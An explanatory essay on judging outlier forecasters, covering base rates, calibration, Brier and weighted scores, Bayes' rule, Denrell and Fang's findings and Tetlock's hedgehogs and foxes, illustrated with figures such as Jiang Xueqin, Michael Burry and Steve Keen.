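# Using the predictions of outlier forecasters without accepting their explanations

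## What an outlier forecast is, and what it contains

An outlier forecast is far from what most informed forecasters say about the same question at the same time. Economists, investors, scientists and intelligence analysts all make them, and few people pay attention until one comes true. The forecaster then has an audience, and usually offers it an explanation of why the event happened, advice on what to do now, and a prediction of what comes next. A minister, an investor or a company board has to decide how much of this to believe.

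Jiang Xueqin, who teaches history and philosophy in Beijing and lectures on YouTube, is a current example of an outlier forecaster. According to NDTV, he predicted in 2024 that Donald Trump would return to power, that Trump would start a war with Iran, and that the United States would lose it. After the first two predictions came true, social media users began calling him "China's Nostradamus", and an American news programme had him on to discuss how the war was going. He says he bases his forecasts on recurring patterns in history and on game theory, and he compared an invasion of Iran to ancient Athens' disastrous Sicilian Expedition. *Meet the Internet's New Iran Expert*, in The Free Press, reported that he also believes a secret alliance of Freemasons, Jesuits and followers of a vanished Jewish sect is plotting to govern the world from Jerusalem. A defence ministry would have to decide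 whether his being right about the war is a reason to plan for an American defeat, and whether his belief in this conspiracy was a reason to ignore his forecast of the war.

### Outliers, extremes and early calls

"Outlier" describes a forecast, while a "contrarian" is a person who often makes outlier forecasts, whether or not they are right. A cautious forecaster may make one outlier forecast in a career.

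The definition compares forecasts made "at the same time about the same question." When Jiang gave his lecture in May 2024, polls and betting markets had the presidential race close to even. His prediction of Trump's return was therefore not an outlier forecast, although it came true and his admirers count it among his successes. His prediction of a war with Iran was much further from common opinion.

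An outlier forecast also differs from an extreme one, which is close to 0% or 100%. If most forecasters put the chance of a recession next year at 5%, a forecast of 2% is extreme but too close to the others to be an outlier. Someone who says 45% is far from the others without being extreme. If the recession comes, that forecaster deserves some credit, despite having thought it less likely than not.

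Early forecasts are harder to tell apart from outliers. A forecaster may speak before others have considered the question, and if they agree once they look into it, the forecast was only early. Or the event may arrive later than the forecaster expected. Michael Burry, the investor who made his name betting against American mortgages before 2008, warned in May 2026 that the stock market might be on the "precipice of a major decline". *Michael Burry Predicts Investors Have Less Than 270 Days To Prepare* (Tiarsmith, 2026) notes that by early October a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had gained about 5% since the warning. Burry then posted that the market was in denial, and that in 2000 and 2008 this stage lasted six to nine months. He named no price and did not say when the present stage began, so the 270 days in the headline are the journalist's inference. Without a deadline, nobody can say whether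 his May warning was early or wrong, and if the market crashed in 2031, his followers could still count the warning as a success.

Outlier forecasters typically predict a discontinuity, a change much larger or faster than the recent past would suggest, such as a crash, a collapse or a technical leap. For technology, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a discontinuity by calculating how many years of progress at the previous rate an advance represents, then subtracting the years that actually passed. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and now a development takes it to 800. Those 200 units amount to 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred "large". Somewhat oddly, a technology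 that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in a day shows no discontinuity by this measure. The result also depends heavily on the past trend used for comparison, which the researchers chose by judgment. Wars and bank failures don't follow such regular trends, but one can still ask how far an event lies outside the recent pattern.

A hit is an event that the forecaster predicted and that occurred. A miss is an event that occurred but that the forecaster did not predict, and a false alarm is a predicted event that did not occur.

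### The four layers of a forecaster's account

A forecast of a coming shock usually has four parts: what will happen (the outcome), when it will happen (the timing), why it will happen (the cause), and what people should do about it (the remedy). The cause and remedy, together with any larger meaning the forecaster sees in the event, make up the interpretation.

The layers can succeed or fail separately. Suppose a retired accountant announces in January that her town's savings bank will fail before the year ends because its managers are stealing from it, and that savers should move their money to the rival bank. Here are four ways things might go.

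- She is right only about the outcome. The savings bank fails, but four years later, after a drought ruins the farmers who owe it money. The managers were honest. The rival lent to the same farmers and fails in the same week.
- She is right only about the timing. A banking crisis hits the town that autumn, but the savings bank, whose managers are honest, survives it and the rival does not.
- She is right only about the cause she named. The managers are indeed stealing, but too little to sink the bank, and savers who moved have paid fees for nothing.
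- She is right only about the remedy. The savings bank is sound and honest, but the rival pays better interest, and savers who moved come out ahead.

If the drought sinks the bank, she will have predicted the failure almost alone, and the local paper will want her views on embezzlement.

The economist Steve Keen and the investor Ray Dalio expect some of the same crises but disagree about the cause. In 2010, readers of the *Real-World Economics Review* voted Keen the economist who had warned earliest and most clearly of the financial crisis. *Economist who called the 2008 crash says the AI bubble has "less than a year to go"* (Kitco News, 2026) reported his prediction, made in August 2026, that the boom in AI investment had less than a year left. Dalio had just written that an American debt crisis was roughly three years off. Keen said he expected some of the same crises at a similar time,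 but he placed their source in private debt, while Dalio placed it in government debt. They also disagree about gold. Dalio told investors to hold 10% to 15% of their money in it, while Keen warned that its price can fall in a crisis, when indebted owners sell it to cover losses elsewhere. If a debt crisis comes in 2029, both men can claim to have predicted it, but they cannot both have been right about where it started.

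Keen's reputation rests on having seen a debt crisis coming in 2007, but he told Kitco News that he does not expect that kind of crisis this time, because demand for credit is fairly low. He instead expects shortages of physical supplies to leave companies unable to pay their debts. So even someone who fully accepts his explanation of 2008 has to judge the new one separately.

### Probabilities, base rates and calibration

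Much published forecasting cannot turn out wrong. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Mouynes (2026) graded 135 year-ahead outlooks from fifteen institutions, including large banks and the IMF. The forecasters had named the event that went on to move markets in only 16% of them. Mouynes, who runs a geopolitical advisory firm and so has her own product to sell, complains that the outlooks give no odds or deadlines. She considers "AI is a risk" a theme, not a forecast. A probability forecast gives both odds and a deadline, as in "there is a 30% chance that the savings bank will fail by 31 December." On 1 January anyone can look up the outcome. But a single outcome cannot show that 30% was wrong, so judging the forecaster takes many such forecasts.

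A probability estimate naturally starts from the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. If a country has 1,000 banks and 5 fail in a typical year, the base rate is 0.5%. Someone with no special knowledge of the savings bank should give a probability near that. A forecaster who says 30% claims to know something that makes this bank sixty times as likely to fail as an ordinary one. Choosing the kind of event takes judgment, since small rural banks in drought years may fail far more often than banks in general.

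Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 50 events, about ten of them should happen. If only two do, the forecaster has been overstating the danger. Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a forecast is useful. If about 0.5% of banks fail each year, someone who gives every bank a 0.5% chance of failing is well calibrated but doesn't help a saver decide which bank to avoid.

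### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale ran from 0 to 2, and most people now halve it.

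He worked through ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The table compares the forecaster's result on the halved scale with what some simpler strategies would have got.

| What the forecaster says | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The ten probabilities the forecaster really gave | about 0.10 |
| 30% on every occasion (the actual frequency of rain) | 0.21 |
| 20% on every occasion (a guess from past climate) | 0.22 |
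| 50% on every occasion | 0.25 |
| "No rain", with certainty, on every occasion | 0.30 |

The person who always rules out rain is right seven times in ten but still gets the worst score, because the score penalizes confident errors heavily. The base rate is the useful comparison for any forecaster. Brier's forecaster did about twice as well as someone who knew only how often it would rain.

A little algebra shows why honesty pays. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is *q* but states *p*. The score the forecaster should expect is

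*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the squared term disappears only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 10% expects a score of 0.09 if they say 10%, and a worse score of 0.34 if they say 60% to sound bold. Statisticians call a score "proper" when forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe. A proper score discourages exaggeration only if somebody scores every forecast. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only after disasters favours those who always predict disaster.

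### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

Scores evaluate many past forecasts together. A decision-maker also needs a way to revise a belief when a single new piece of evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. For example, if 40% of banks that are about to fail cancel their dividend, and 5% of other banks do so too, a cancelled dividend has a likelihood ratio of 40 ÷ 5, or 8, in favour of failure.

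Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

With a base rate of 0.5%, the odds of the savings bank failing start at 1 to 199. If it cancels its dividend, the odds become 8 to 199, or a probability of about 4%. Counting banks gives the same answer. Of 1,000 banks, 5 will fail, and 2 of those cancel their dividends. About 50 of the 995 sound banks also cancel theirs, so about 2 in 52 of the banks that cancel, or 4%, will fail. Even quite strong evidence for a rare event can leave the event improbable. Getting from 0.5% to the accountant's 30% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 85, and it is fair to ask an outlier forecaster what that evidence is.

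The rule works for explanations and for people as well as for events. If Keen's theory and Dalio's make a debt crisis in 2029 equally probable, the crisis would have a likelihood ratio of 1 between them and would not favor either theory. A detail on which they differ, such as whether the trouble begins with companies or with government bonds, would help decide between them. To judge a forecaster, we ask how often someone without insight would have made the same call. A hit is no evidence of insight only if someone without any would have been just as likely to score it. Mouynes objects that Jiang has made hundreds of predictions, most of them unresolved or wrong, and concludes that a hit "is not evidence", which goes too far as a general rule.

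### Two opposite errors

A decision-maker who treats a forecaster's account as a single package can go wrong in two directions.

One error is to dismiss a forecast because its explanation is bad, much as many geologists dismissed continental drift because Alfred Wegener could not name a force strong enough to move continents. People sometimes expect the right thing for reasons they state badly or don't know they have. Even when a forecast rests entirely on a worthless argument, rejecting the argument should return us to the probability we would have given the event without it, not a lower one. A ministry that put the chance of war with Iran at 10% before it heard of Jiang had no reason to lower the figure on learning that his explanation involved Freemasons.

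The opposite error is to accept the explanation because the forecast came true. Many rival explanations could also have led someone to expect a war between the United States and Iran, including ordinary ones about nuclear programmes and regional alliances. The war is therefore hardly a reason to prefer the secret-society explanation, which was very improbable to begin with. The same caution applies to Jiang's next prediction, an American defeat, which depends on claims about mountainous terrain, long supply lines and twenty years of Iranian preparation. A military analyst can examine each of those claims directly, and would need to do so whether or not Jiang had been right about the war.

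## What one correct outlier call shows about the forecaster

Jiang Xueqin's admirers take his correct prediction of the war with Iran as proof that he understands world affairs better than the experts do. The strength of that evidence depends on why people make outlier forecasts and on how many people with no special insight would have predicted the same war.

### Why people make outlier forecasts

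Some outlier forecasters have better information. A bank examiner who has read a bank's loan files may expect it to fail while every outside analyst thinks it is sound. If she could publish the files, the disagreement would end. Others have the same information as everyone else but a different model of how the world works. Before 2008, any economist could look up how much American households and companies had borrowed. In Keen's theory, private debt was a cause of crises, but it played little role in most other economists' models.

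Chance produces outliers too. If fifty competent economists estimate next year's inflation by rough methods, the highest estimate is probably the highest because its errors happened to point upwards. Overreaction spreads the estimates further apart. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports a controlled experiment and a study of betting and financial markets, which found that people change their minds too much in response to weak evidence and too little in response to strong evidence. So many outlier forecasts probably come from people who overreacted to weak evidence. But when the evidence for a shock is strong, most people respond too little, and someone who responds correctly ends up far from the rest.

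In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Jerker Denrell, a professor of behavioural science at Warwick Business School, describes a correct outlier forecast by the economist Sung Won Sohn. Sohn was one of the few people in a Wall Street Journal survey to predict high inflation when the consensus forecast was low, and he came closest of all to the actual figure. He credited a small clue from a visit to a Californian jeans maker, who could not keep up with demand for his $250 jeans. Sohn reasoned that if people would pay that much for jeans, they must have money to spend. In the two previous rounds of the survey, he had finished 43rd and 49th out of 55.

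Finally, forecasters can benefit from standing out. In 1999 the economists David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum modelled forecasters whose income depends partly on accuracy and partly on publicity, which goes to whoever comes closest in a given year. Even if they all have the same information, some gain by moving away from the consensus, because a correct forecast near it means sharing the credit with many others. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler reached a similar result for stated probabilities in a 2007 paper. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, it is rational for forecasters who want to beat their rivals to state extreme probabilities and accept a worse score on average.

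Even a proper score stops encouraging honesty when only the winner gets a prize. Suppose twenty forecasters all believe that the chance of a recession is 30%, and a newspaper gives a prize for the best Brier score. If they all say 30%, they tie, and each has a one in twenty chance of the prize. If one of them says 60% instead, that forecaster has a 30% chance of winning, because he or she wins outright if the recession comes. The exaggeration worsens the forecaster's expected score from 0.21 to 0.30 but makes the prize six times as likely.

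Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in 2006 that forecasters exaggerate what they privately know when they compete for a single prize, but move their forecasts towards the consensus when they mainly want clients to think them well informed. An outlier forecast is therefore more informative from a central bank economist, who would suffer for being wrong alone, than from a television pundit, who would gain an audience by standing out. Econlib, an economics website, suspected that Nouriel Roubini, who became famous for his warnings before 2008, made forecasts mainly to set himself apart.

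### How a correct extreme call can point to poor judgment

Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting a runaway success may be a sign of bad forecasting. Extreme outcomes are rare and the evidence for them is usually noisy, so a careful forecaster seldom predicts one, even when one is about to happen. People who rely on gut feeling or overreact to a promising sign predict extremes much more often, so they make up a large share of those who correctly predict one. They also make larger errors the rest of the time, so the people who foresaw the extreme may well be worse forecasters, on average, than the people who did not.

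In an invented example, sales of a toy company's new products follow a bell curve with an average of 100,000 units and a standard deviation of 10,000. Before each launch, two forecasters see the same market test, whose error also has a standard deviation of 10,000. Because the test's error varies as much as sales do, the best forecast is halfway between 100,000 and the test result. The careful forecaster predicts that midpoint, while the excitable forecaster repeats the test result. A bestseller is a toy that sells more than 120,000 units, which about one in 44 does. The careful forecaster predicts a bestseller only if the test result is above 140,000.

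| | Careful forecaster | Excitable forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (sales in thousands) | 50 | 100 |
| Share of bestsellers foreseen | 6% | 64% |
| Share of bestseller predictions that come true | 61% | 18% |

If the company employs equal numbers of both kinds, about ten in eleven of the people who foresee any given bestseller are excitable. If it promotes the people who foresaw the bestseller, most of its top jobs go to its worse forecasters. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Christina Fang, a management professor at New York University and Denrell's co-author, argued that, for this reason, "forecasters of the year" awards might go to "a procession of cranks".

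The last row of the table shows that when the careful forecaster predicts a bestseller, the prediction comes true 61% of the time. An extreme forecast from someone who rarely makes one is strong evidence, and the company should act on it without waiting to see how the toy sells. The excitable forecaster's predictions are also useful. Both forecasters saw the same test, so anyone who knows the excitable one's habit can recover the careful forecast by halving the distance between the excitable forecast and 100,000.

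Audiences rarely make this correction, because they hear of the forecaster only after the event. Joe Keohane of the Boston Globe, in an article excerpted by *Inside the Paradox of Predictions* (2011), pointed out that someone, somewhere, foresees almost every event, however strange. He added that one accurate call can make a forecaster overconfident and lead to even bolder predictions.

### The experiments and the Wall Street Journal survey

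Denrell and Fang compared their model with two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts. According to the introduction to Harvard Business Review's interview with Denrell, people in the experiments whose wild bets proved correct were on average the worst predictors, although others remembered them for their correct calls. Participants in the experiments had no television audience to attract, and Denrell thinks personality explains much of their boldness.

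The professional forecasts came from the Wall Street Journal's regular survey of about 50 economists, between July 2002 and July 2005. According to the Boston Globe's account, quoted in FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011), Denrell and Fang counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the economists' average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes were less accurate overall. The analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed the actual figures by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other experts.

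This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If economists expect inflation of 2.5%, a figure of 3% counts as extreme, so the study is about people who foresee moderate surprises. The three years were also calm ones for the American economy, with no recession or financial crisis. Permanent pessimists therefore had little chance to be right about anything large, and forecasters who were good at spotting crises could not show it.

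Denrell and Fang found a correlation of 0.53 between an economist's rate of correct extreme forecasts and the size of the economist's average error. A reviewer on Daily Speculations, the website of the speculator Victor Niederhoffer, criticized the short period studied and argued that some such correlation would arise by chance, since anyone who often strays far from the average will make both more correct extreme forecasts and more large errors. That is true, but it restates the mechanism in Denrell and Fang's argument more than it refutes it. If straying at random produces correct extreme forecasts, then those forecasts are poor evidence of skill. The objection does weaken any claim about psychology, because the survey data cannot be used to distinguish people who overreact from people whose estimates are merely noisy.

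Denrell chose this survey because he thought its members had no incentive to make bold predictions. That seems doubtful, because the newspaper praises its winners by name. When The Wall Street Journal reviewed its panel's forecasts for 2024 in 2025, it congratulated five economists, including Sohn. Neither a few bad rounds nor one good year two decades later shows whether the jeans were a sound guide to inflation.

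An article carried by WBAA (2012), a public radio station in Indiana, offered the opposite lesson from the years after the survey. It said that for nearly a decade "the most accurate forecasts have come from the fringe", which had been right about both the crisis and the weak recovery. But the writer gave no scores for the fringe as a whole and picked out its members after they had been right. The same article reported Roubini's view that the worst of the next catastrophe would come in 2013 or 2014, but the economy grew modestly in both years.

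A harder problem for Denrell and Fang is that the user may not want average accuracy. A pension fund can tolerate an inflation forecast that is half a point out every quarter, but a crash could ruin it. FT Alphaville accepted the study's result but noted that the consensus tends to miss even ordinary recessions, so an investor who follows the most accurate forecasters will usually get no warning of one. It also argued that forecasts are useful for the information and reasoning in them. Roubini's 2006 speech to the IMF, on how a fall in house prices could spread through the financial system, would have been worth reading even if the recession had been mild. Whether a rare warning is worth many false alarms depends on how much the user would lose from a missed crash and from acting on false alarms, which accuracy scores don't measure.

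### The forecaster's dilemma

Journalists and courts usually examine forecasts after a disaster. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court cleared the scientists in 2015. If their convictions had stood, the safest course for an Italian seismologist would have been to raise the alarm after every tremor.

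Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, and use a simulation to show how badly it can distort a comparison. Each of 10,000 outcomes is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know and a part that nobody can know. The outcomes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the unknowable part accounts for two thirds of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knows the first part and forecasts it. The "unconditional" forecaster knows neither part and always forecasts zero. The "extremist" also knows the first part but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their mean squared errors over all the cases and over only those where the outcome was in the top 5%.

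| Forecaster | All cases | Top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist does about ten times worse than the perfect forecaster over all cases, but better on the extreme outcomes alone, because most of what makes an outcome extreme here is luck. The top 5% of outcomes average about 2.1, but the knowable part of them averages only about 0.7, so the perfect forecaster predicts about 0.7. The extremist predicts about 3.2, which happens to be closer to 2.1.

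The size of the effect depends on how predictable the events are. When Lerch and colleagues made most of the outcome knowable, the perfect forecaster ranked first even when judged only on extreme outcomes. Judging astronomers only on the eclipses that occurred would therefore distort their evaluation very little. But luck and hidden causes play a large part in stock market crashes, wars and earthquakes, so judging forecasters only on the ones that occurred can rank the worst forecaster first.

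### Scoring forecasters without rewarding alarm

The simplest remedy is to score every case, including the quiet years whose forecasts nobody remembers. Doing so makes the extremist's error of 6.96 obvious.

A second remedy is to group cases by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened. Across all the occasions when the extremist forecast a value of 3, the outcomes average 0.5, which makes the exaggeration obvious. When the perfect forecaster predicts 1, the outcomes average 1. For someone who predicts crashes, this means listing all the warnings and counting how many were followed by a crash. Journalists usually start from a crash and look for people who warned of it.

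Some users who care much more about extremes than about ordinary cases may want to count the extreme cases more heavily. Doing this naively brings the dilemma back. Suppose a fund weights a forecaster's Brier score ten times as heavily in crash years as in quiet years. A forecaster who believes the chance of a crash is 5% would get the best expected score by saying about 34%. If the fund counted only the crash years, the forecaster would get the best score by saying 100%, whatever the forecaster believed.

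Statisticians have found a way round this, which is to put the extra weight on certain questions instead of on certain years. The fund might ask every year for the probability that shares will fall by more than 20%, by more than 30% and by more than 40%, and score all the answers whether or not shares fall. The forecaster then gains nothing by exaggerating, because each quiet year brings a penalty for needless alarm. The general version for a quantity such as inflation is the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score:

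∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, and **1**{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the actual outcome *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score for the threshold *z*. The weight *w*(*z*) is large for thresholds that matter to the user and small or zero for the rest, and the integral adds up the weighted scores across all thresholds.

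When Lerch and colleagues applied this score to their simulation, with weight only on the region of the top 5%, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the unconditional forecaster 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The score clearly separates the extremist from the other two, but the gap between the perfect and unconditional forecasters is so small that it would take a long record to detect. In further simulations, they found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better of two forecasts. For most purposes, then, having a forecaster's complete record matters more than using a weighted score.

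Meteorologists met the same problem when they began comparing AI weather models with traditional physics-based models. Some studies found the AI models worse at predicting extremes, and others found them better. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the European weather centre's physics model, using the same forecasts of record heat, cold and wind from 2022. The physics model tended to come first when only the records that occurred were scored. The AI models generally came first under weighted scores that covered every case. The AI models predicted too few records, so they missed more, while the physics model predicted records more often and had more false alarms.

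AI weather models learn by minimizing their average error, which pulls their predictions towards the middle, much as the careful forecaster at the toy company predicts 110,000 after a test result of 120,000. Biegert and colleagues found that the difference in scores came mainly from miscalibration. The two types of model were about equally good at telling dangerous days from ordinary ones, but differed in how readily they predicted a record. Scores alone can't determine which habit is better. One of the weighted scores penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size, but city officials who worry more about heat deaths than needless warnings might prefer the opposite weighting.

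### A thousand forecasters and one crash

When someone correctly predicts a crash, a decision-maker wants to know how likely it is that the person has real insight. Imagine that 1,000 forecasters say each year whether the market will crash, and that this year it does. Fifty of them have insight, and each predicts a crash 40% of the time when one is coming and 2% of the time when none is. Another 50 predict a crash every year, and the remaining 900 predict one at random 1% of the time.

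| | Number at the start | Called the crash | Called it, with at most one false alarm in ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insightful | 50 | 20 | 19.7 |
| Always predict a crash | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 900 | 9 | 9.0 |
| Share who are insightful | 5% | 25% | 69% |

Of the 79 people who called the crash, 20 are insightful, or about 25%. This is five times their share of the original group, so a correct call is real evidence of insight. The likelihood ratio is about 6.4, because 40% of insightful forecasters called the crash and about 6% of the rest did. But someone who called the crash still probably lacks insight, and is most likely one of the 50 who predict a crash every year.

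Checking forecasters' records rules out the permanent pessimists, who have ten false alarms in ten quiet years, and keeps nearly all the insightful forecasters. The probability that a remaining forecaster is insightful rises to about 69%. Mouynes's complaint that Jiang has made hundreds of other predictions is therefore relevant. So is Burry's failure to set a deadline, because without one his false alarms can't be counted.

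A second correct call may be weaker evidence of insight than one expects. If there is another crash, and the insightful forecasters again have a 40% chance of calling it, about 8 of them will have called both, along with all fifty permanent pessimists. If all we know about a forecaster is that they called both crashes, the probability that they are insightful is only about 14%, lower than after the first crash. If we also know that they raised at most one false alarm in ten quiet years, the probability is about 99%. Denrell said in his interview that even two successful bold predictions are more likely a fluke. That holds in this example when the forecaster's other predictions are unknown, but it is badly wrong for someone with so few false alarms.

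A forecaster's record of false alarms also affects how much we should trust the next warning. Suppose crashes come in one year out of ten, and a person who called the last one now predicts another. If we know nothing else about the person, the warning should raise our probability of a crash from 10% to about 11%. If we also know that the person has had at most one false alarm in ten years without a crash, the warning should raise our probability to about 65%.

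Denrell went too far when he said that successful bold predictions don't signal competence "at all". They do in this example, although at the toy company they signal a lack of competence because half the forecasters there are excitable. The difference depends on how common exaggerators are. Here, at least 375 of the 950 forecasters without insight would have to predict a crash every year before a correct call made insight less likely. Nobody has taken a census of crash forecasters, so the 25% is only an illustration. But false alarms are often easy to look up, and in this example we learn more from them than from the hit.

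### Why the most successful may not be the ablest

Rankings based on long records of success can also mislead. The organization theorist James March showed in 1991 that as the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be whoever takes the biggest risks, even if that person's average performance is poor. In 2012 Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued that the very top performers may be less able, on average, than those just below them. Liu and Tsay (2023) explain in *A normative theory of luck* that in many fields early success brings advantages that lead to more success, and that people differ much more in how strongly this process helps them than in ability. A spectacular result therefore mostly shows that the process helped the person a lot. Moderately high results owe less to it, so they are better evidence of ability.

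Among 8,297 acts on the American singles chart from 1980 to 2008, those that reached the top 20 placed their next single between 40th and 45th on average. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single. Liu and Tsay advise record companies to sign acts from the second group.

The result applies only partly to forecasters. A song becomes popular partly because it is already popular, but an inflation forecast doesn't become more accurate because people admire the forecaster. If we rank forecasters by their scores over many questions, we have no particular reason to distrust the person at the top, beyond the usual allowance for luck. Rankings by fame or wealth are more doubtful. An investor who borrowed heavily to bet on one crash can end up far richer than someone who made better predictions for twenty years, and will probably be better known.

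Fame also changes what later successes show. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, analysed cases where one success makes the next one easier. In one of their examples, half the people are able and half are not. On the first attempt, the able succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%, so a success raises the probability that a person is able from 50% to 60%. Success brings resources, which raise the chances on the next attempt to 70% for the able and 59.5% for the others. A second success then raises the probability that the person is able only to about 64%. If failure instead cuts the chances on the next attempt to 50% for the able and 5% for the others, a person who fails and then succeeds has an 87% probability of being able.

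Denrell and colleagues found the pattern in data on hockey players and music downloads. They did not test it on forecasters, but it probably applies to some of them. After a famous call, a forecaster can hire researchers, buy data and speak to finance ministers, any of which could help someone of modest ability make the next correct call. An unknown analyst who makes the same call without these advantages has given better evidence of skill.

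## What forecasting tournaments show about bold forecasters

Television pundits rarely give odds or deadlines, so nobody can compile a full list of their false alarms. In forecasting tournaments, everyone answers the same questions with probabilities, and the organizers score every answer, including those about years when nothing dramatic happened, so false alarms are recorded too.

### Tetlock's study of 284 experts

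The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large study of this kind from 1987 to 2003 and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports that he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He asked them about subjects inside and outside their own fields. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as inflation rising, falling or staying the same, and the expert gave each a probability. Tetlock collected 82,361 forecasts. Other accounts give about 28,000, probably because they count the three probabilities for each question as one forecast.

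Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity, so they had no audience to impress with a bold answer. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that the average expert still did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Statistical models did better than any of the experts.

Some experts were better than others, and the difference lay in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed two labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs "know one big thing" and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things and combine them case by case. Hedgehogs more often called events certain or impossible. They also tended to hold more extreme opinions, though not every hedgehog is a contrarian, since a hedgehog's big idea may agree with the consensus.

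Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs. They also did better on discrimination, which *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) describes as a measure of how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Foxes did slightly better than random guessing, and hedgehogs did clearly worse. *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, gives the most detailed account of the reasons. Hedgehogs predicted too much change, and their long-range forecasts in their own fields were especially weak, perhaps because knowing more helped them defend their theory.

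Tetlock also measured how far the experts changed their minds after learning the outcome, as a share of the shift Bayes' rule required given the odds they had stated beforehand. Foxes made 59% of the required shift after a wrong forecast and 60% after a correct one. Hedgehogs made only 19% after a wrong forecast but 80% after a correct one. A contrarian who seems surer than ever of an explanation after a famous success may likewise have gained much confidence from that success while losing little from earlier false alarms.

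### Are the false alarms worth it?

Hedgehogs have a reasonable defence. If missing a war is far worse than preparing for one that never comes, a defence ministry may be better served by an expert who warns too often than by one with good average scores. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock accept that when something really surprising happens, some hedgehog can usually claim to have predicted it. They call the question of whether such hits are worth the false alarms "a value judgment". A summary of a talk by Tetlock from the Long Now Foundation (2007) lists the civil war in Yugoslavia and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait among the hedgehogs' hits. Their failures included a global depression and a Dow Jones index of 36,000. (The Dow did pass 36,000 in 2021, long after the optimists of the 1990s had expected it to.)

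In an invented example, a hedgehog and a fox each watch 100 countries for a year, and ten of the countries have a coup. The hedgehog warns of 46 coups, six of which happen. The fox warns of eight, three of which happen. The hedgehog has three more hits and 35 more false alarms, so the defence works only for someone who thinks a missed coup is at least twelve times as bad as a false alarm.

Some experts defended their forecasts by saying they had made "the right mistake", meaning that they had knowingly erred on the safer side. Tetlock tested this defence by rescoring the forecasts under more lenient rules, but Collins reports that the adjustment did not close the gap. One reason may be that hedgehogs erred in opposite directions. LeCompte notes that extreme optimists and extreme pessimists both lowered the hedgehogs' scores, and a rule that forgives needless warnings of disaster would not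 help those who kept predicting booms.

Other adjustments did no better. Tetlock gave forecasters extra credit for being both extreme and right, but no reasonable amount made up for the times they were extreme and wrong. Adjusting for question difficulty helped foxes as well as hedgehogs. Partial credit for near misses, such as a coup that almost succeeded, helped hedgehogs more because they had made more wrong predictions. But they needed an implausibly large amount of it to catch up, and they were unwilling to let their rivals use the same excuse. LeCompte concludes that the foxes kept a significant lead after all the adjustments.

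These tests can't identify the best expert for every user, because someone who minds missed disasters enough will do best with whoever warns most often, even an expert who warns every time. Such a user still doesn't need a hedgehog. The fox in the example could warn whenever the chance of a coup is above 10% instead of 50%, and would then catch more coups and raise more false alarms. Foxes were better at telling dangerous countries from safe ones, and an expert can't improve at that on request as easily as they can start warning more often.

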